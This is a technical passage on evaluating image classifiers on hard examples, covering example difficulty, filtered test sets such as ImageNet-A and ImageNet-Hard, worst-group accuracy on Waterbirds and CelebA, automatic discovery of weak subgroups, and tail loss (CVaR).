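Other signals come from the training process. The consistency score, or c-score, is the share of networks trained without an image that classify it correctly. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, estimated it by training 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each image was therefore left out about 25 times, enough for only a rough estimate.

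Training hundreds of networks on ImageNet would take a lot of compute, so Mayo and colleagues used learning speed instead. They trained one ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tested it after each epoch. Each image's score is the fraction of these tests in which the network classified it correctly. An image that the network gets right from the tenth epoch onwards scores 0.90, while one it gets right only from the eightieth scores 0.12.

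Baldock and colleagues' own measure, prediction depth, is based on the layers of a trained network. The network transforms an image in a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. After selected layers, Baldock and colleagues find the 30 training images with the most similar lists and record the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every recorded label matches the network's final prediction. Suppose the labels from layer 0 (the image itself) to layer 5 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog, and the final prediction is dog. The prediction depth is then 3, because the label at layer 2 was still cat.

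The calculation doesn't use the test image's label, so it works on unlabelled images. In Baldock and colleagues' tests, networks tended to classify images with a low prediction depth correctly and to learn them early. An image's depth in one network also predicted how often 24 other networks agreed on its label. Depths were similar across training runs and between two convolutional networks, but less so between a convolutional network and a plain network without filters.

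A low depth doesn't guarantee a correct answer, however. Some images look so much like another class that many networks settle early on the same wrong label. Baldock and colleagues separate kinds of difficulty by measuring an image's depth twice, once in networks trained on it and once in networks not trained on it. If the depth is low without training on the image but high with it, the image looks like another class, and its label may be wrong. If the depth is high without training on the image but low with it, this suggests that the image is ambiguous until the network learns its label. If both depths are high, the image remains ambiguous even with its label.

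### Do these signals match human difficulty?

Measures of difficulty taken from a network agree only loosely with how long people need to recognise an image. Mayo and colleagues computed learning speed and prediction depth for the images in their viewing-time experiment, using simple trained classifiers at each layer instead of nearest-neighbour votes. They also measured the smallest deliberate pixel change that would alter ResNet-50's prediction. On average, the network learned the images that people needed longer to recognise later in training and settled on a prediction for them in later layers, and smaller pixel changes were enough to alter that prediction. But when Mayo and colleagues used all three signals to sort images into short, medium and long viewing times, they sorted only 47.7% correctly, compared with a third for random guessing.

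Learning speed and prediction depth tracked viewing time only on images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. On the images it got wrong, learning-speed scores were low whether people found the image easy or hard. This seriously limits the use of these measures for building a hard subset, which consists largely of images that networks get wrong.

The signals also indicate that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet, although people need similar viewing times for both. ImageNet contains few chairs lying on their backs, so signals from a network trained on it reflect both how hard an image is to make out and how much it differs from the training data. The signals are still a reasonable way to find images that will be difficult for similar networks, but difficulty for people must be measured separately.

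### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard

The most direct way to find images that a classifier gets wrong is to run it on a large collection and keep its errors. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They chose 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that confusing them would be a serious error, like calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a minor one, like mixing up two breeds of terrier. They then downloaded images of those classes from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label photographs of wildlife.

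Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each image. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the image if any crop led to a correct answer, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 images, so that a few common mistakes would not dominate. Finally, they selected clear images of a single class by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the first step, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the selection by hand. The whole set has 7,500 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who worked on it could classify about 90% of them.

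Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, used a stronger filter, CLIP ViT-L/14. They suspected that many errors on existing test sets come from poor framing, such as a small or off-centre object. They therefore resized each image to 36 scales and cropped each version at nine positions. They kept an image only if CLIP misclassified all 324 crops.

Few ordinary photographs met this condition. CLIP correctly classified 96.8% of ImageNet images and 98.5% of ImageNet-A images in at least one attempt, and even AlexNet managed 90.0% on ImageNet. These figures overstate how well the classifiers would perform in use, because a user wouldn't know which of the 324 answers to trust, and random guessing would succeed on about 32% of ImageNet images. But they suggest that many images in the existing sets are hard mainly because of how they are framed. Enlarging the centre of each ImageNet-A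 picture was enough to raise ResNet-50's accuracy from almost zero to 14.6%.

Taesiri and colleagues started with 13,925 images that CLIP misclassified, drawn from ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and six kinds of corrupted ImageNet image. They removed 295 that were plainly unusable, such as an entirely black picture labelled "great white shark". They then removed 2,280 whose labels reviewers had not accepted and 370 from pairs of classes that overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The final set has 10,980 images, though they estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still faulty.

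A classifier's score on ImageNet-Hard depends a good deal on how well it recognises sketches. CLIP failed every attempt on 11% of ImageNet-Sketch, about 5,500 images, so roughly two fifths of the images initially collected for ImageNet-Hard must have been sketches.

### How the filter biases the comparison

Taesiri and colleagues tested the same classifiers on both sets. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, using one standard crop per image.

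| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 0.2 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8 | 9.6 | 18.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0 | 71.3 | 1.9 |

ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer trained without captions) and CLIP are nearly tied on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, which ResNet-50 helped to select, ResNet-50 comes last, behind the much weaker AlexNet and below the 0.5% that random guessing among 200 classes would give. On ImageNet-Hard, which CLIP helped to select, CLIP comes last and AlexNet beats it by more than five points. ResNet-50 and CLIP each score near zero on the dataset they helped to select because the builders kept only images that the model had failed on, so these results don't show that AlexNet is better at recognising difficult objects.

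The bias extends to models that resemble the filter. Suppose three classifiers each get 20% of a large pool of images wrong, and the first is used as the filter. The second, a similar model, shares 80% of the filter's errors, and the third shares only 30%. On the filtered set, their accuracies would be 0%, 20% and 70%, though they were equally accurate on the pool.

ImageNet-Hard shows this pattern. A version of CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes larger images wasn't used to select the dataset's images, yet its accuracy is only 2.0%. Taesiri and colleagues also tested 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, and all scored below 16%. EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network from a different family, takes still larger images and reached 39.0%. Its higher resolution probably helped, so the filter is probably not the only reason for its lead over CLIP.

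Randomness in training adds a further bias, because two runs of the same network get different images wrong, as Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments showed. Suppose a filter keeps the images that one network gets wrong. An image that half of all runs get right has an even chance of being kept, and a second run would then get it right half the time. Retraining the filter network would therefore seem to improve it even if the new copy were no better. ImageNet-A's use of two networks, ten crops and a 15% limit makes such chance successes less common.

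Filtered sets can still reveal real weaknesses. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that was not used to select ImageNet-A, scored about 2% on it, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet images of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found recurring causes of error, such as networks associating snow with shovels, or hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Convolutional networks evidently share many of these weaknesses, so when one misclassifies an image for such a reason, another often will too.

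The safest use of a filtered set is to compare models that are about equally different from the model used for filtering, and to leave that model out of the ranking. Comparisons over time are also affected by the filtering. A new classifier's lead over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A reflects both progress and the selection of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. The scores in the table date from 2023, so they illustrate this bias better than they describe current ability.

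### Why hard images and shifted images are different

Difficult images are not necessarily out-of-distribution (OOD), and OOD images are not necessarily difficult for people. A blurred photograph from ImageNet's own source can be hard to classify, while a person immediately recognises a clear drawing of a banana, even though it is OOD for a network trained on photographs.

The viewing-time results separate the effect of image difficulty from that of the shift to ObjectNet. ResNet-152 is 93.8% accurate on easy ImageNet images. Its accuracy is 8.3 points lower on easy ObjectNet images, 21.1 points lower on hard ImageNet images, and 63.1 points lower on hard ObjectNet images. The last drop is more than twice the sum of the other two, so difficulty lowers this network's accuracy much more when the images are also unfamiliar. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the corresponding drops are 0.7, 25.8 and 28.0 points.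 The shift to ObjectNet barely affects its accuracy, but difficulty still reduces it by about a quarter.

ObjectNet may also be a smaller shift for CLIP than for models trained on ImageNet, because CLIP's training images were far more varied. Whether an image is OOD depends on the model's training data, but its minimum viewing time is the same for every model.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, make a similar distinction between hard samples and OOD data for models that answer questions about images. They describe hard samples as coming from the sparse tail of the training distribution, such as images of blurred or partly hidden objects, or of similar classes like dogs and wolves. Their benchmark is meant to contain OOD data, but it shows that the two are difficult to separate in practice.

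Lin and colleagues paired everyday and street photographs with the names of objects in them. They had CLIP and BLIP-2, another model trained on images and text, score how well each name fitted its photograph. A model flagged a pair if it scored the name below 0.05 or scored another object name higher. Pairs that both models flagged formed the harder part of the benchmark, and pairs that only one flagged formed the easier part. People then checked samples of the pairs. When asked whether the named object was in the picture, GPT-4o was right on 92.0% of ordinary pairs, 73.4% of the easier out-of-distribution (OOD) pairs and 65.1% of the harder ones.

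This method again selects images by model failure, so it could equally well pick out hard ID images. Lin and colleagues replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with other scoring models and found that the tested models' accuracy changed by no more than about two points. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on one filter, but all the scoring models were trained to match images with text, so they may fail on the same images.

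To show that the pairs are OOD, Lin and colleagues examined the training data of 50 open models. They applied the same selection to COCO's training pictures and checked whether the text accompanying each picture in a model's training data ever mentioned the object. For 49 of the 50 models, they could say with 95% confidence that the text mentioned the object in at most 5% of pairs. 27 models also met a stricter limit of 2%. This is better evidence of a shift than low accuracy is. The models had trained on COCO pictures, but they had seldom seen text linking the picture to the selected object. For example, a caption for a kitchen photograph might leave out a half-hidden cup at the back, which would also be hard to spot.

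The case is weaker for closed models such as GPT-4o, whose training data are not public. Lin and colleagues argue that the pairs are also OOD for these models, because their accuracy falls by about as much as that of two open models. But hard ID images could cause just as large a fall. Measuring people's viewing times on the same pairs would help show how much of the fall comes from difficulty alone.

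## How are weak groups of images found and scored?

Hard images chosen one at a time may have nothing in common. If a classifier's errors share a trait, such as an unusual background, an evaluator can predict where it will fail, and its builders can collect more pictures of that kind. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of a_1, a_2, …, a_m

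Each a is the accuracy within one of m groups. Average accuracy is the mean of these accuracies weighted by group share, so it can't fall below the smallest of them. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest average that a change in group shares could produce if accuracy within each group stays the same.

### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a widely used test of this kind, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier must tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. The background is therefore spuriously correlated with the type of bird, and a classifier that used only the background could label 95% of the training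 images correctly.

The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Since that is 5% of the waterbirds, the set must contain about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, with about 180 of the landbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% on this mixture but 0% accuracy in both small groups.

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the rare combinations have enough images for a usable measurement. Sagawa and colleagues then calculate average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

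They compared two ways of training a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Standard training minimises the mean loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the group labels to put more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 passes | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Group DRO, 300 passes | 97.4 | 76.9 |
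| Standard, one pass | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Group DRO, one pass | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The two networks trained for one pass have almost the same average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 79 points. Waterbirds on land carry only 1.2% of the weight in the average, so if they are the worst group for the network in the first row, raising their accuracy from 60% to 100% would add just 0.5 points to its average. After 300 passes, both networks label every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so the weakness appears only on new images.

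With settings tuned for each method, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group and 93.5% on average, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for standard training. The better network therefore depends on how many waterbirds on land the user expects.

These figures are from 2019. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, from December 2025, reports 96.8% average and 79.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without using group labels. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, then picks the class under which a new image is most probable. The classifier here is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. It predicts the class that lets it remove noise from the image most accurately. An ordinary classifier can get a low training loss from the background alone, but a generative classifier models the whole image, so it has to learn the bird as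 well.

Ordinary networks in the same experiments averaged 88.8% and scored 32.2% in the worst group. They did worse than Sagawa and colleagues' networks partly because all the models were trained on Waterbirds alone, without prior training on ImageNet, so the 79.4% can't be compared directly with group DRO's 91.4%. The diffusion model also has about 15 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, although larger ResNets did not do better on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the face photographs with very few blond men, the generative classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 69.4% but lowered the average from 92.4% to 91.2%. The generative classifier is also slow because it tests every class separately.

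### Classes as groups, and the harm from cropping

The easiest groups to form are the classes, since every test image already has a class label. Scoring each class separately can show that a change in training helped most classes but hurt a few.

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) report that random cropping can lower accuracy on some classes even though it raises average accuracy. Random cropping is the most common form of data augmentation, which means altering the training images so that the network sees more variety. The network trains on a random piece of each picture, enlarged to full size. Most modern training recipes include random cropping. When it was introduced for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%. The harm can also carry over to other data. They report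 that random cropping during ImageNet training lowered a network's later accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%.

Much of the drop in the iNaturalist example could be chance, because it is the largest among thousands of classes. Repeated training gives better evidence. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared each of five networks trained with random cropping to each of five trained without it, making 25 pairings. On average, 12.3% of ImageNet's classes did worse with cropping. Seventeen classes did worse in more than 70% of the pairings, and "cassette player" did worse in all of them, by 22 points on average. Barn spiders did worse in 80% of the pairings, but the drop in those pairings was only 7.7 points, about a third of what Balestriero and colleagues found.

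Some of the harm that cropping appears to do to individual classes comes from the labels used for scoring. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50s with different strengths of cropping and scored them on the original labels and on reassessed ones, which allow an image more than one correct answer. For the 50 classes that cropping hurt most on the original labels, accuracy fell by 5% on those labels but by 1% on the reassessed ones. Accuracy on the barn spider class fell from 63% to 47% on the original labels, but on the reassessed labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

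On the reassessed labels, 37 classes still lost more than 4% in accuracy, compared with 83 on the original labels, though none lost more than 11%. These counts are probably somewhat high because Kirichenko and colleagues define a class's drop as its best accuracy at any cropping strength minus its accuracy at the strongest. This difference can't be negative, so random variation would produce a drop even in a class that cropping didn't affect.

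Kirichenko and colleagues traced the remaining harm from cropping to overlaps between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but still be labeled "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Crops from the class "car" therefore lower accuracy on the class "wheel". This helps explain why Balestriero and colleagues failed to fix the problem by cropping only the classes that benefited. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the cropping for classes that the network had begun to predict too often, which raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy within each class would miss the cause, because the class whose cropping needs to change may show no drop in accuracy.

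### Recorded metadata and human annotation

Classes are too coarse to separate a gull at sea from a gull in a forest. Some data sets come with records that allow finer groups, such as the hospital, the camera, or the region and date in WILDS. Such groups take no extra work to create and often match the ways users' data will differ. But an evaluator who knows only the hospital cannot tell which staining method or scanner caused the errors. Photographs from the web often have no useful records.

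People can supply the missing information. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had trained annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical pictures of its class. The annotators ticked which of 16 traits set the image apart, including its pose, size, lighting, colour and texture, and whether a person or another object blocked the view. They ticked pose and background for about 80% of the images, so groups based on those traits would have included most of the set. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore kept one main trait per image, the ticked trait closest in meaning to the annotator's written explanation.

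They score a classifier on each trait with an error ratio:

error ratio = error rate on images with the trait / error rate on all images

A ratio of 1 means the classifier does as well on these images as it does overall. A vision transformer with 84% average accuracy had ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, blocked views and subcategory (an unusual breed or type within the class). It got about a third of those images wrong, compared with 16% overall. The model had little trouble with pose, although rotating the objects in ObjectNet changed accuracy by 20 points. ImageNet contains few extreme poses, and an image that is unusual mainly in its pose is otherwise typical of its class.

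Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined about 2,200 models and found much the same weaknesses in all of them, regardless of architecture or training method. They also found that augmentation can help with some traits and hurt with others. Random cropping made ResNet-50 relatively better on unusual poses and partly visible objects but worse on unusual subcategories. Random colour changes helped with colour and darkness but made pose more of a problem.

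Only one annotator judged each image in these groups, apart from a subset used to check quality. The typical pictures were those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence, so the annotations partly depend on that one network. The original ImageNet labels are also less reliable for images with the traits on which models do badly, so the high error ratios may come partly from wrong labels.

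### Automatic discovery

Annotating 50,000 images is expensive, and annotators can only mark traits that somebody thought to list. Automatic methods instead look for groups in the classifier's errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method in *Domino*. It works in three steps, illustrated here with their example of a bird detector that has learned to rely on the sky and reports birds in empty skies.

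First, CLIP or a similar model turns every image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and so do phrases that describe them. For example, the embeddings of pictures of empty skies are close to one another and to the embedding of the word "sky".

The second step sorts the images into groups that are similar in both content and type of error. Each group j has a typical embedding, with some spread around it, and its own frequencies of labels and predictions. The method scores how well an image fits a group by multiplying probabilities:

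fit = P(j) × P(embedding | j) × [P(label | j) × P(prediction | j)]^γ

P(j) is the group's share of the images. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the groups until they fit the whole set of images as well as possible. The number γ controls the balance between content and errors. If γ is 0, the groups depend only on content, so a group of sky images would mix correct predictions with false alarms (images labelled "no bird" but predicted "bird"). With a larger γ, the false alarms tend to form their own group. If γ is too large, that group might contain false alarms that have nothing else in common.

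The last step describes each group in words. The method averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which leaves what is distinctive about the group. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted weak groups in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some groups were rare in the training data, some were groups in which a spurious correlation did not hold, and some had many wrong labels. Domino recovered 36% of the groups in 1,235 tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase for describing a group was the group's name or a synonym in 34.7% of the tests with rare groups, 41.0% with spurious correlations and 39.0% with wrong labels.

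A recovery rate of 36% means the method missed nearly two thirds of the planted groups. This figure may slightly understate its performance, because a trained classifier can have other weak groups that nobody planted, and finding one of those counted as a failure. But the planted groups all had simple definitions, and real weaknesses may be harder to describe. The main measure also checked only whether the top ten images in a discovered group belonged to the planted one, so a method could pass while leaving out most of the planted group's images.

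For spurious correlations in photographs, simply sorting the images by label and prediction worked better than Domino's grouping step. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give users a false sense of security, and recommend ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled images as well.

### Groups from visual concepts

A method that starts from errors needs test images that the classifier gets wrong. If every waterbird in the test set is on water, no errors will reveal that the classifier relies on the background. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) avoids this problem by starting from the training images.

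Choi and Lim train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each CLIP embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sand, a shell or a striped texture, which they call a concept. To find out which concepts matter for a class, they hide the part of an image where a concept appears and measure how much this lowers CLIP's score for the match between the image and the class name. They also measure how well the hidden part matches the name on its own. A concept that scores high on the two tests combined is a target concept for the class, such as a turtle's shell. The others are context concepts, and a context concept that is unusually strong in a class counts as a bias concept. One bias concept for the leatherback turtle is the beach, where about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of the animal were taken.

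One test measured how well methods retrieve images with a known spurious trait. On Waterbirds, all ten of ConceptScope's top images had the right trait, compared with nine out of ten for Domino. On NICO++, which has more varied backgrounds, the shares were 73 to 74% for ConceptScope and 24% for Domino. The task suits ConceptScope because the traits accompany a class in the training data, and Domino doesn't examine that data.

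Choi and Lim then use the concepts to divide an ordinary test set into four groups: high target and high bias, high target and low bias, low target and high bias, and low on both. An image counts as high on a concept if the concept is stronger in it than in the average training image of the same class. Across 34 classifiers trained on ImageNet, accuracy tended to fall from the first group to the last, and the same was true on ImageNet-Sketch.

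An evaluator can compare accuracy on images that show the turtle clearly, with and without a beach, to see how much the classifier depends on the turtle's usual setting. Accuracy on images where the turtle is faint or partly hidden mostly reflects how hard those images are. Choi and Lim use the group with neither a clear turtle nor a beach as a substitute for an out-of-distribution test set, but low accuracy there combines the effects of the missing beach and the hard-to-see turtle. All the groups depend on CLIP, so a trait that CLIP represents poorly will not form a group.

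### Objects outside their usual context

The choice of groups can change which training method looks good. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) tested classifiers that detect whether an object is present in an everyday photograph. The difficult images were either "hard positives", which show the object without its usual context, or "hard negatives", which show the context without the object, such as a road with no cars.

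They defined context in two ways. The first uses hand-drawn outlines of everything in the photographs. Something counts as context for an object if, averaged over training images that contain the object, it covers at least 5% more of the picture than the object does. By this definition, grass is context for cows, and a dining table is context for bowls. The second definition compares an image's captions with typical captions for pictures of the object, to capture what the whole scene is about. Cows on a pavement are a hard positive under the first definition, because there is no grass, but not under the second, because the picture is still about cows. A photograph of a giraffe with a few cows in the grass behind it is a hard positive for cows under the second definition but not the first.

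Madras and Zemel scored each classifier on the hard images by the probability that it ranks a picture with the object above one without it. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The results for everyday photographs are averages over 12 kinds of object.

| Hard images | Standard training | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.929 | 0.238 |
| Everyday photographs, context from outlines | 0.865 | 0.911 | 0.046 |
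| Everyday photographs, context from captions | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.023 |

Group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds is about five times its advantage on the first set of everyday photographs and ten times its advantage on the second. Madras and Zemel conclude that semi-artificial sets like Waterbirds may overstate how well methods that use group labels work. On Waterbirds, the training groups exactly match the test groups. In the everyday photographs, the training groups were based on each object's main context, which fits the outline definition fairly well and the caption definition less well. Madras and Zemel also picked the 12 objects on which standard training did especially badly by the outline definition, which may have widened the difference between the last two rows.

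### Groups inside groups

A group's accuracy is itself an average, so it can hide a weak subgroup just as overall accuracy can hide a weak group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* shows this on Waterbirds by changing the mix of species within the smallest group, which notably lowered worst-group accuracy for most of the methods tested. A score of 91% on waterbirds on land therefore holds only for roughly the same mix of gulls, ducks and other species as in the test set.

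Training methods can tolerate imperfect groups to some extent. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant traits, such as glasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct labels and 37.8% for standard training. Measuring accuracy on the original groups required the correct labels at test time. Evaluators can use worst-case subpopulation loss to search for weak groups without defining them in advance, but someone must still choose which attributes to search over.

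### Noise in small groups

If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is a, its measured accuracy on n images from that group has this standard error:

standard error = √[a(1 − a)/n]

Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors of this kind, from which the formula can be used to calculate group sizes. On Waterbirds, standard training has a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% with a standard error of 1.9 points, which implies about 640 test images in that group. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 5,794 images in the whole test set. If waterbirds on land had made up 1.2% of those images, as in the training set, there would have been only about 70 of them, and the standard error would have been nearly 6 points.

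CelebA's test set is not balanced, and the standard errors imply only about 180 images in its worst group. Group DRO scored 88.9% on that group, with a standard error of 2.3 points. A simpler method that shows the network equal numbers of images from each group scored 83.3%, with a standard error of 2.8. If the two errors were independent, the difference of 5.6 points would have a standard error of 3.6, so it could easily be chance. Testing both methods on the same photographs should make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the formula leaves out variation between training runs. The generative classifier of 2025 scored 69.4% on CelebA, only 0.5 points (about one photograph in a group of 180) above the best ordinary network in the same comparison, which had trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond faces.

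### Why the lowest score is too low

Taking the minimum adds a bias of its own. Suppose that a classifier is exactly 80% accurate on each of ten groups, and that the test set has 100 images from each. The standard error for one group is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and the chance that a given group scores 75% or lower is about 13%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is:

1 − 0.87^10 = 75%

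In each row of this table, the true accuracy is 80% in every group, but the lowest of the ten scores is about 74% on average. An evaluator who reported that score as worst-group accuracy would wrongly imply that one group is weaker than the others. This bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the groups get larger.

| Number of groups | Images per group | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
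| 4 | 640 | 78% |
| 10 | 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 60% |

The first row resembles Waterbirds, where the bias is far too small to explain a gap of 33 points between average and worst-group accuracy. The last row has the same number and size of classes as the ImageNet validation set. Even if a classifier were equally good at all 1,000 classes, its worst class would typically score 20 points below the average. Real classes do differ in difficulty, but a worst-class score of 60% would not be evidence of that. The bias also makes it unfair to compare worst-group accuracies from test sets with different numbers or sizes of groups, because splitting the same images into more groups lowers the expected minimum.

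An evaluator can remove the selection effect by splitting the test images in half, finding the worst group on one half and scoring that group on the other. The second score is an unbiased estimate of that group's accuracy. It may still be higher than the true minimum, because the group that scores worst on the first half may not be the worst overall.

Checking groups on separate images is especially important when the groups are discovered automatically, because the discovery method searches many possible groups and uses the classifier's errors to form them. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit Domino on one set of images and check the groups on another. To measure accuracy within a discovered group, the evaluator should also assign the new images by content alone. If the classifier's predictions help decide which images belong to the group, the measured accuracy will be low partly because of how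 the images were chosen.

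## How is loss on the worst part of a test set computed?

Worst-group accuracy depends on the choice of groups. An evaluator can avoid that choice by sorting the test images by loss and averaging the largest losses. The result is called the tail loss, or conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a term from finance.

### Sorting and averaging

The evaluator picks a fraction α, such as 10%, and computes the classifier's loss on each of the n test images. Sorting the losses from largest to smallest gives L_(1), L_(2) and so on, and the tail loss is the average of the first k of them, where k is α times n:

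tail loss = [L_(1) + L_(2) + … + L_(k)] / k

The table compares two models on ten images.

| | Loss on nine images | Loss on the other image | Average loss | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 3.25 | 0.37 | 3.25 | 1.65 | 0.69 |

Models A and B have the same average loss, but on the worst 10% of images (here a single image) the loss is 1.00 for A and 3.25 for B. On its worst image, A gives the labelled class a probability of 37%, while B gives it 4%. Tail loss equals the average loss when α is 100% and approaches the largest single loss as α shrinks.

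When α times n isn't a whole number, the image at the edge of the tail counts in part. The worst 15% of ten images is one and a half images, so A's tail loss is (1.00 + 0.5 × 0.30) / 1.5 = 0.77. An equivalent formula handles such cases automatically:

tail loss = the smallest value, over all cutoffs t, of t + [max(0, L_1 − t) + … + max(0, L_n − t)] / (α × n)

For model A and α = 10%, a cutoff of 0.30 gives 0.30 + 0.70/1 = 1.00, as before.

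Papers define α differently. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) uses it for the fraction of losses left out of the average. Its test of a vision transformer on CelebA with α = 0.2 therefore averages the worst 80% of the losses, not the worst 20%.

Tail loss also limits how high the average loss can go under some distribution shifts. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that tail loss equals the highest average loss that reweighting the data can produce, if no image's weight grows by a factor of more than 1/α. At α = 10%, it is an upper limit on the average loss after any shift that makes no image more than ten times as common. Such a shift could raise the share of hard images from 5% to at most 50%. Reweighting can't produce pictures that the test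 set lacks, however, so tail loss on photographs sets no limit on the loss on sketches.

### Each model's own worst images, or the same images for all

If A's loss of 1.00 is on a photograph of a shovel in snow and B's loss of 3.25 is on one of a sea turtle on a beach, comparing their tail losses means comparing A on the shovel with B on the turtle. B is better on the shovel, with a loss of 0.05 against A's 1.00, while A is better on the turtle, with 0.30 against B's 3.25.

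Comparing each model on its own worst images helps someone who must deploy one of them and can't predict which images it will receive. A model's average loss on its worst images is also an upper limit on its average loss on any subset of the same size, including subsets nobody has thought to check. For example, A's average loss can't exceed 1.00 on any tenth of this test set.

Testing all the models on the same fixed subset shows which does better on particular images, such as those that people take longest to recognise. Loss on that subset and tail loss can change separately. If B's builders corrected its error on the turtle but the new version failed just as badly on another photograph, its loss on the turtle would fall and its tail loss would stay at 3.25.

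An evaluator who wants a fixed subset shouldn't take it from the images on which one of the competing models has the highest loss. A and B would each win on the other's worst image, for the same reason that CLIP and ResNet-50 do badly on the test sets they were used to filter. It is fairer to choose the subset by human viewing times or by the errors of models outside the comparison.

### Why zero-one loss adds nothing

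Tail loss is only informative with a graded score. Under zero-one loss every image scores 0 or 1, so sorting simply puts the errors first. If a classifier gets 40 of 1,000 images wrong, its worst 10% consists of those 40 errors and 60 correct answers, and the tail mean is 0.4. If it gets 240 wrong, the worst 10% consists entirely of errors and the tail mean is 1. For an error rate e, the general formula is:

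tail mean of zero-one loss = the smaller of 1 and e/α

This loss ranks two models exactly as average accuracy does if both have error rates below α, and ties them at 1 if both error rates are at or above α. A classifier with 89% accuracy on ImageNet has an 11% error rate, so at α = 10% it would tie with one that got every image wrong.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) use this formula in *Boosted CVaR Classification* to prove that, among deterministic classifiers, which always give the same image the same label, one with the lowest average error on a data set also has the lowest tail mean of zero-one loss on it, for every α. Training methods that target the tail therefore offer no advantage over minimizing average error when these classifiers are judged by that tail mean.

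The result doesn't hold for classifiers that choose at random. Zhai and colleagues imagine five models, each 90% accurate, such that at least four of the five are right on every image. If a program picks one of the five at random for each prediction, its expected loss on any image is at most 0.2. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but its tail mean at α = 10% is 0.2, compared with 1 for any of the five models alone. The example is generous, because a deterministic majority vote of the five models would get every image right.

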